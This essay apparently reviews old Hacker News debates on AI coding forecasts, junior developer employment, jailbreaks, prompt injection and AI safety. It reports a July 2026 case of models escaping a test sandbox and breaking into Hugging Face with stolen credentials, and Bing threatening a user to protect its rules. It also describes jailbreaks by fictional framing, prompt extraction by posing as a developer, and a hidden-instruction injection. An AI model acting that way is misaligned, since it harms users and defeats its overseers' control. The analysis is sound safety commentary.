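By the end of 2023 many programmers had settled into using the models for particular tasks. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, had spent at least a year before ChatGPT existed on machine learning experiments with the programming library Keras. When he moved to another library, PyTorch, he let a model write the code instead of studying the documentation. In a field full of needless complexity, he wrote, "an idiot who knows everything is a precious ally". His description is close to the comparison with a junior programmer,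 but he valued the model for a breadth of knowledge that no junior has.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini estimated in *How I Use AI* (2024) that models made him at least 50% faster at writing code for his projects. People judge their own speed poorly, so the number shouldn't carry much weight. He also complained that most people he read online either expected AI to automate every job within three years or insisted that it had contributed nothing. Earlier doubts persisted too, and in May 2024 Hacker News discussed *I'm puzzled how anyone trusts ChatGPT for code*.

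### How the forecasts have held up

Several comments from the two threads gave a date, or something close to one.

| User | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| qualudeheart | an open equivalent of GPT-4 | "a few years" from March 2023 | met |
| steve_adams_86 | models able to do junior developers' work | 2030 | largely met for writing code |
| youniverse | headcount and pay at tech firms cut by half (posed as a question) | December 2032 | not on course overall |
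| dTal | everyone running such models on phones | 2033 | partly met, far ahead of time |
| md5crypto | a service that builds and deploys a revenue-earning application, after which it's "game over" for programmers | 2036 | the service exists, and so do the programmers |

The forecasts about running models locally were too cautious. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's launch, Meta released a downloadable model of roughly the same quality, and that autumn Apple began shipping a small language model on its newer phones. By November 2026 Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter model on his laptop and using it to interpret model weights.

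Forecasts mostly underestimated how well models would code. In December 2022 pkilgore thought programmers would be fine until a model could change existing code, and pornel answered that it already could, one function at a time. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now work across whole projects, partly because they use real tools instead of Degrave's kind of terminal. *Can LLMs Be Computers*, a post on OpenAI's forum, explains that the model writes a command for a tool such as Python or git, a computer runs it, and the model reads the actual result. An agent given QuadmasterXLII's git problem could run the help command and see that the option wasn't listed. The same post discusses an attempt by the company Percepta to build an interpreter for programs into a model's own weights instead of relying on outside tools.

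In 2022, Jack000 predicted that once developers connected a model to a compiler and trained it on the results, 90% of those who build routine database applications would lose their jobs. The technical part of the prediction was good, since laboratories now train models on code that a machine can run and check. But job losses have been nowhere near that scale. Jack000 and md5crypto both wrongly assumed that a model able to write the code would remove the need for the person who had been writing it.

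Checking AI-written code is a large part of the work left for programmers. CharlesW (2025) submitted an article to Hacker News under the title *Vibe coding has turned senior devs into 'AI babysitters'*, which is roughly the job qualudeheart had described. In 2026, the Linux developer Jarkko Sakkinen rejected the comparison of coding agents to junior developers, because he had never met a junior who masked bugs and took shortcuts as often as agents do. Someone replied that all the juniors they had met did so, and that agents had improved their colleagues' code.

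Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that the number of employed software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. youniverse had imagined the whole workforce halving over ten years, which at a steady rate means losing about 6.7% a year, or about 17% over the period studied. Employment fell slightly faster than that among the youngest developers, but nowhere near as fast among the rest. Of the undated forecasts, the best match is ineedausername's, that firms would need fewer engineers "especially on the junior and mid level".

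It is harder to tell how much of this AI caused. The decline began when ChatGPT had only just appeared, after a pandemic hiring boom and during a sharp rise in interest rates. Even without AI, a hiring freeze would hit the youngest hardest, because they don't yet have jobs. In 2022, rvz had named both the new tool and the end of low interest rates as causes.

Employers' statements don't settle the question. In December 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business called replacing junior developers with AI "one of the dumbest ideas", and the thread on his remark, which birdculture (2025) submitted, reached 1,073 points. He gave an opinion but no hiring figures. The programmer and author Kent Beck argued that month, in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, that AI shortens the expensive period before a new developer becomes productive, if the developer uses it to learn. If he is right, juniors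 are now a better investment, but the managers he talked to still said they couldn't spare the time to train them.

The part of lordswork's question that remains open is whether juniors do learn that way. When spaceman_2020 described his new habit in 2022, burkaman warned him that finding and judging answers was a skill, and that a beginner wouldn't notice what ChatGPT had left out. In March 2026 a commenter on beabetterdev's thread *AI is making junior devs useless* went further, advising learners to avoid AI altogether until they had "built the muscles". The shortage of seniors that lordswork foresaw would take years to appear, because developers who failed to get a first job in 2023 would only now be approaching senior level if they had been hired.

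### Having a model grade old comments

Picking forecasts by hand from two threads risks cherry-picking. A more systematic method is *HN Time Capsule*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built at the end of 2025. It used ChatGPT 5.1 to review the Hacker News front pages of December 2015. For each of 30 articles a day over 31 days, the model used a web browser to compare the discussion with what had happened since, and graded the users on how prescient they had been. The 930 calls cost about $60, so covering December 2022 and March 2023 in the same way would cost about $120.

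The grades would need careful interpretation. md5crypto was right about the service, ten years too pessimistic about the date and wrong about the consequence, so a single grade for that comment would mostly depend on which part the model based it on. A model with access to the outcome may also grade a vague comment as an accurate prediction. For example, steve_adams_86 wrote only that GPT might get "there" by 2030, and readers have to infer what "there" means from the rest of the conversation.

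Luck is a problem for any ranking of users. If a thousand people each made five forecasts with an even chance of being right, about 31 would get all five right by luck and fill the top of Karpathy's "Hall of Fame". Front pages are also a selective sample, and a thread with 86 points could easily be missing from them. For 2022 and 2023, it is also odd to ask a language model to judge who was right about language models.

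Some of this can be fixed. One model could extract each forecast and its deadline, and another could grade it without seeing the username or votes, while people checked a sample by hand. Grading after ten years would also be fairer than after four, because most of the forecasts in the table aren't due until the 2030s and a grader in 2026 would have to judge them on their progress so far.

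## Jailbreaks, Bing's threats, and the argument about safety

On Hacker News, "AI safety" could mean stopping a chatbot from writing something offensive, or stopping a future system from doing serious harm. One user complained that companies had taken over the term to mean protecting their brands. In 2023 most of the evidence came from small, often comic failures, and users disagreed about how much these could teach anyone about larger ones.

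### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and unprompted misbehaviour

A jailbreak is a request worded to get an answer that the developers trained the model not to give. The usual methods were role-play and fictional framing. In a mid-2023 thread about ChatGPT's refusals, a Hacker News user described asking for a scene in which a few people fight. ChatGPT refused, but wrote the scene once the user said the characters were aliens from a violent culture.

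In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. In March 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl hid a line on his page telling Bing to call him an expert on time travel, and Bing did. Unlike a jailbreaker, who gets the answer they wanted, someone who asked Bing about Riedl got a false answer and had no way of knowing why. Many people in 2023 also used "prompt injection" more loosely, for any attempt to override a chatbot's hidden instructions.

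A model can also misbehave when nobody is trying to make it. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that one of the company's chatbots had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) later identified the chatbot as an apparent preview of the new Bing for users in India.

### Refusals as censorship

Around the end of 2022, Hacker News users discussed ChatGPT's refusal to argue that fossil fuels were better than renewable energy. One thought OpenAI was right to prevent the spread of climate change denial, but concluded that nobody should trust a model they hadn't trained themselves. Others easily got ChatGPT to make the argument. One asked directly and received a case for fossil fuels followed by their drawbacks, and another had it write the argument for a villain in a story.

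Users also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and then answered it when they sent it again. A single response is therefore poor evidence of whether ChatGPT had a policy of refusing that request. To demonstrate political bias, a user would have to send matched requests many times and compare the refusal rates. In mid-2023 one user asked for poems about Andrew Jackson and the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh and got both, but tried only that pair, and only once.

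In June 2023, mcmoor asked in *How do you implement censorship to a LLM?* how OpenAI built refusals into its models. lionkor replied that OpenAI shouldn't, comparing a restricted model to a pen that writes only nice words. lionkor argued that if somebody made drugs from a model's recipe, that person would be to blame. But a model, unlike a pen, may supply the part its user couldn't have written. The comparison works better for the fight scene, where the user already knew what they wanted and nobody was at risk.

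A user in the mid-2023 thread attributed the refusals to fear of appearing on the front page of a newspaper. That plausibly explains the caution about swearing and fictional violence, which could embarrass a company without doing much damage, but it doesn't cover every case. Another user listed three customers a company might turn away: a government buying election propaganda, a gang wanting a scam bot, and a startup using the model to build a competitor. The user pointed out that only the last refusal would be purely the company's own choice.

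### Is the information already public?

Several users thought jailbreaks mattered little because a web search would find what ChatGPT refused to provide. They were right about single, well-known facts. But a beginner may not know what to search for or which page is wrong, and a model can answer follow-up questions. The argument also covers only information. A gang running a scam mostly lacks people to write the messages, and a search engine can't write them.

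A better argument against restrictions was that people could run unrestricted models themselves. One user recommended a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA for fiction because it would write what ChatGPT wouldn't. If an open model can do the same harm, restricting the hosted one only inconveniences people. The argument is weaker when open models are much less capable than closed ones, as they were in 2023.

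Many jailbreakers had no use for the answers. In April 2023, Metz reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* on people who did it for the challenge. The number of jailbreaks in circulation was therefore a measure of how weak the safeguards were, but little evidence of how much harm was being done.

### Can developers patch jailbreaks?

At the end of 2022, one user suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" partly to collect jailbreaks and disable them. That user had tried many jailbreaks and found that most no longer worked. Another had received a racial slur in a Dutch answer, but ChatGPT refused the same request a week later. By mid-2023 some old tricks had stopped working, but others in the thread still found that breaking the safeguards took almost no effort.

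Both observations fit the way the safeguards work. When a programmer fixes an ordinary bug, the same input no longer triggers it, and the programmer can often show why similar inputs won't either. Training a model to refuse changes how likely it is to answer, across more wordings than anyone can list. If each new wording had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 300 independent ones would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Patches can make an attack slower and more expensive, which may deter a bored teenager, but they don't rule it out.

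The mid-2023 thread was about research that tried to predict ChatGPT's refusals from the question alone. The classifier was right for 76% of 1,009 hand-labelled test questions. One commenter thought this was low and took it as a sign of how little anyone understood about the model. That may be so, but the classifier was trained on labels from another classifier that was only 92% accurate. ChatGPT also sometimes refused a question and later answered it, so even a perfect method would score below 100%.

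### Training, instructions and filters

If a user can talk a model out of its rules, training on human feedback evidently doesn't give the developer dependable control. One Hacker News user went further and argued that OpenAI could never prevent such jailbreaks without removing what made the model useful, because the flexibility that lets a model write a convincing murder mystery also lets it describe how to commit a murder.

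This is a good argument about training alone, but companies can combine training with other controls. mcmoor guessed that OpenAI added hidden instructions to every request. ClassyJacket doubted it, because users had made Bing reveal its hidden instructions and would presumably have done the same to ChatGPT. breput proposed a second, independent model to check the first one's answers, so that fooling the first would not be enough.

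In the mid-2023 thread, a user argued that Microsoft relied heavily on instructions, while OpenAI's training was more robust. Bing would end the conversation, or write an answer, delete it and suggest changing the topic, whereas ChatGPT could simply decline. But others pointed out that OpenAI also ran a separate moderation filter, which marked messages in red and sometimes removed them.

Users also found that ChatGPT stopped partway through the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which is long out of copyright, but would give the passage in another language. They guessed that OpenAI was filtering its output against a list of protected books. If so, the filter was blocking harmless text and failing to catch the same text in translation.

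### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft announced its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot, on 7 February 2023. Eight days later, *Bing* by the software developer Simon Willison (2023) collected the chatbot's strangest conversations. When a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, Bing answered that it wasn't out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It eventually demanded an apology, adding, "You have not been a good user." In a long conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, Bing told him that it loved him and that he was unhappily married.

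Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had got Bing to print its hidden instructions by posing as one of its developers. The instructions gave the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and described its rules as "confidential and permanent". He then asked Bing what it thought of him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. Bing searched for his name, found his posts about the instructions, called him a potential threat, and replied that its rules were more important. It said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first".

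Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on these written instructions where OpenAI had used human feedback. ChatGPT hadn't produced anything in two and a half months like what Bing produced in a few days, which gives the idea some support. But the products differed in other ways. Bing could search the web, and Microsoft confirmed in March that it had been running an early version of GPT-4, while ChatGPT still used GPT-3.5.

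By 17 February Microsoft had limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty messages a day. Willison thought long conversations might have pushed the instructions out of the context window. That could explain what happened to Roose, but not the threat to von Hagen. Bing's reply to von Hagen repeated the phrase "confidential and permanent" and several of the rules, so the instructions were still in the context window. His question had also set Bing's rules against his safety, and its answer favored the rules, which the instructions described at length.

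Willison found the episode very funny, and stressed that a system predicting the next token was not having a crisis. He also thought it disqualified the product, because a search engine that invents financial figures is worse than none. He reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023) that his post had received over a million visitors by 24 February, some of them from Hacker News and a tweet by Elon Musk. A year later, in *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), he described the episode more darkly as "our first encounter with manipulative AI".

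Hacker News users who looked back on Bing in mid-2023 mostly treated it as a product failure. They discussed what Microsoft had left out of the training, and one thought the company wanted to forget the episode, as it had with Tay, the chatbot it withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post racist messages.

The developer Armin Ronacher was more worried, even though Bing could only produce text. He had once joked about giving ChatGPT access to a server, and now wondered what a model like this would do with one. One Hacker News commenter compared connecting a model to dangerous equipment with wiring a computer's CD tray to a gun's trigger, and blamed whoever did the wiring. That may be fair, but assigning blame doesn't reduce the danger, and companies have since given models a great deal of access. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken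 out of an isolated test environment, found a previously unknown flaw that got them onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A joke that became a citation

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023. Someone on Hacker News joked that Google, which is known for closing its products, had already shut Bard down, and someone else used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure. A user then asked Bard when Google would shut it down, and Bard answered that this had already happened, citing the Hacker News comment. The user tweeted the answer, and a news site wrote about the tweet. Willison recorded on 23 March that Bing was citing the news story as evidence that Bard had been shut down.

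Bing failed to distinguish an article about a false claim from an article that made the claim. Nobody had jailbroken it, the joke contained no instructions, and Bing had followed its rule to support factual statements with search results. Prompt injection exploits a related weakness, since a model that can't identify a page's purpose may also treat its contents as instructions.

### The pause letter and the signers' motives

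On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, was circulating an open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute hadn't checked signatures properly at first, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun found his name on the list even though he hadn't signed.

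The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, accepted the letter's list of risks but objected that a pause at GPT-4's level would stop OpenAI from advancing while the signers' companies caught up. The suspicion was reasonable in Musk's case, because he had incorporated a rival AI company earlier that month. It fits less well with academic signers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a signer who stands to gain from a pause may still be right about the danger.

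thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, was on balance glad of the letter, but thought its standard for approving new systems would be hard to meet. The signers wanted developers to be confident beforehand that a system's effects would be positive, which nobody could have shown for GPT-4.

The AI safety researcher Eziler Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a pause wasn't enough and that governments should shut down the development of advanced AI. When chwolfe resubmitted *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* in 2025, gnabgib linked to the main Hacker News thread from 2023, which had 219 points and 404 comments. The high number of comments relative to points suggests that users argued over the article.

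By mid-2023 Hacker News users were also suspicious of the leading companies. Some dismissed talk of doom as hype, and one saw the companies' interest in regulation as a way to keep competitors out. Another feared obedient AI more than rebellious AI and hoped for systems that could disobey, because a government with unquestioning killing machines would no longer need soldiers willing to follow its orders. Someone else wanted a machine to carry out human decisions, so that there would always be a person to punish.

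The most useful reply distinguished refusing an order from acting against the person who gave it. A weapon that won't fire on civilians is safer than one that will, but a weapon that may fire on its owners is not. ChatGPT was only refusing orders, though people found this irritating. The July 2026 break-in was much closer to acting against the people in charge, since the models took actions nobody had authorised.

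No company paused in 2023. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he hadn't expected it to stop them, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". An executive in that position may sincerely believe the risks are real and still keep going if stopping alone would only give a competitor the lead.

After the break-in, 1,224 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter of their own about being able to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signers he had spoken to wanted a pause to be possible but didn't want one immediately. Spinellis's suspicion hardly applies to people who work for the leading laboratories, though a sceptic could still accuse them of wanting to protect their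 employers' lead.

### Safeguards against misuse since 2023

breput's suggestion of a second model to check the first turned out to be a good one. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that models checking both the requests and the answers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in 23 still got through. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made sixteen of them would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer.
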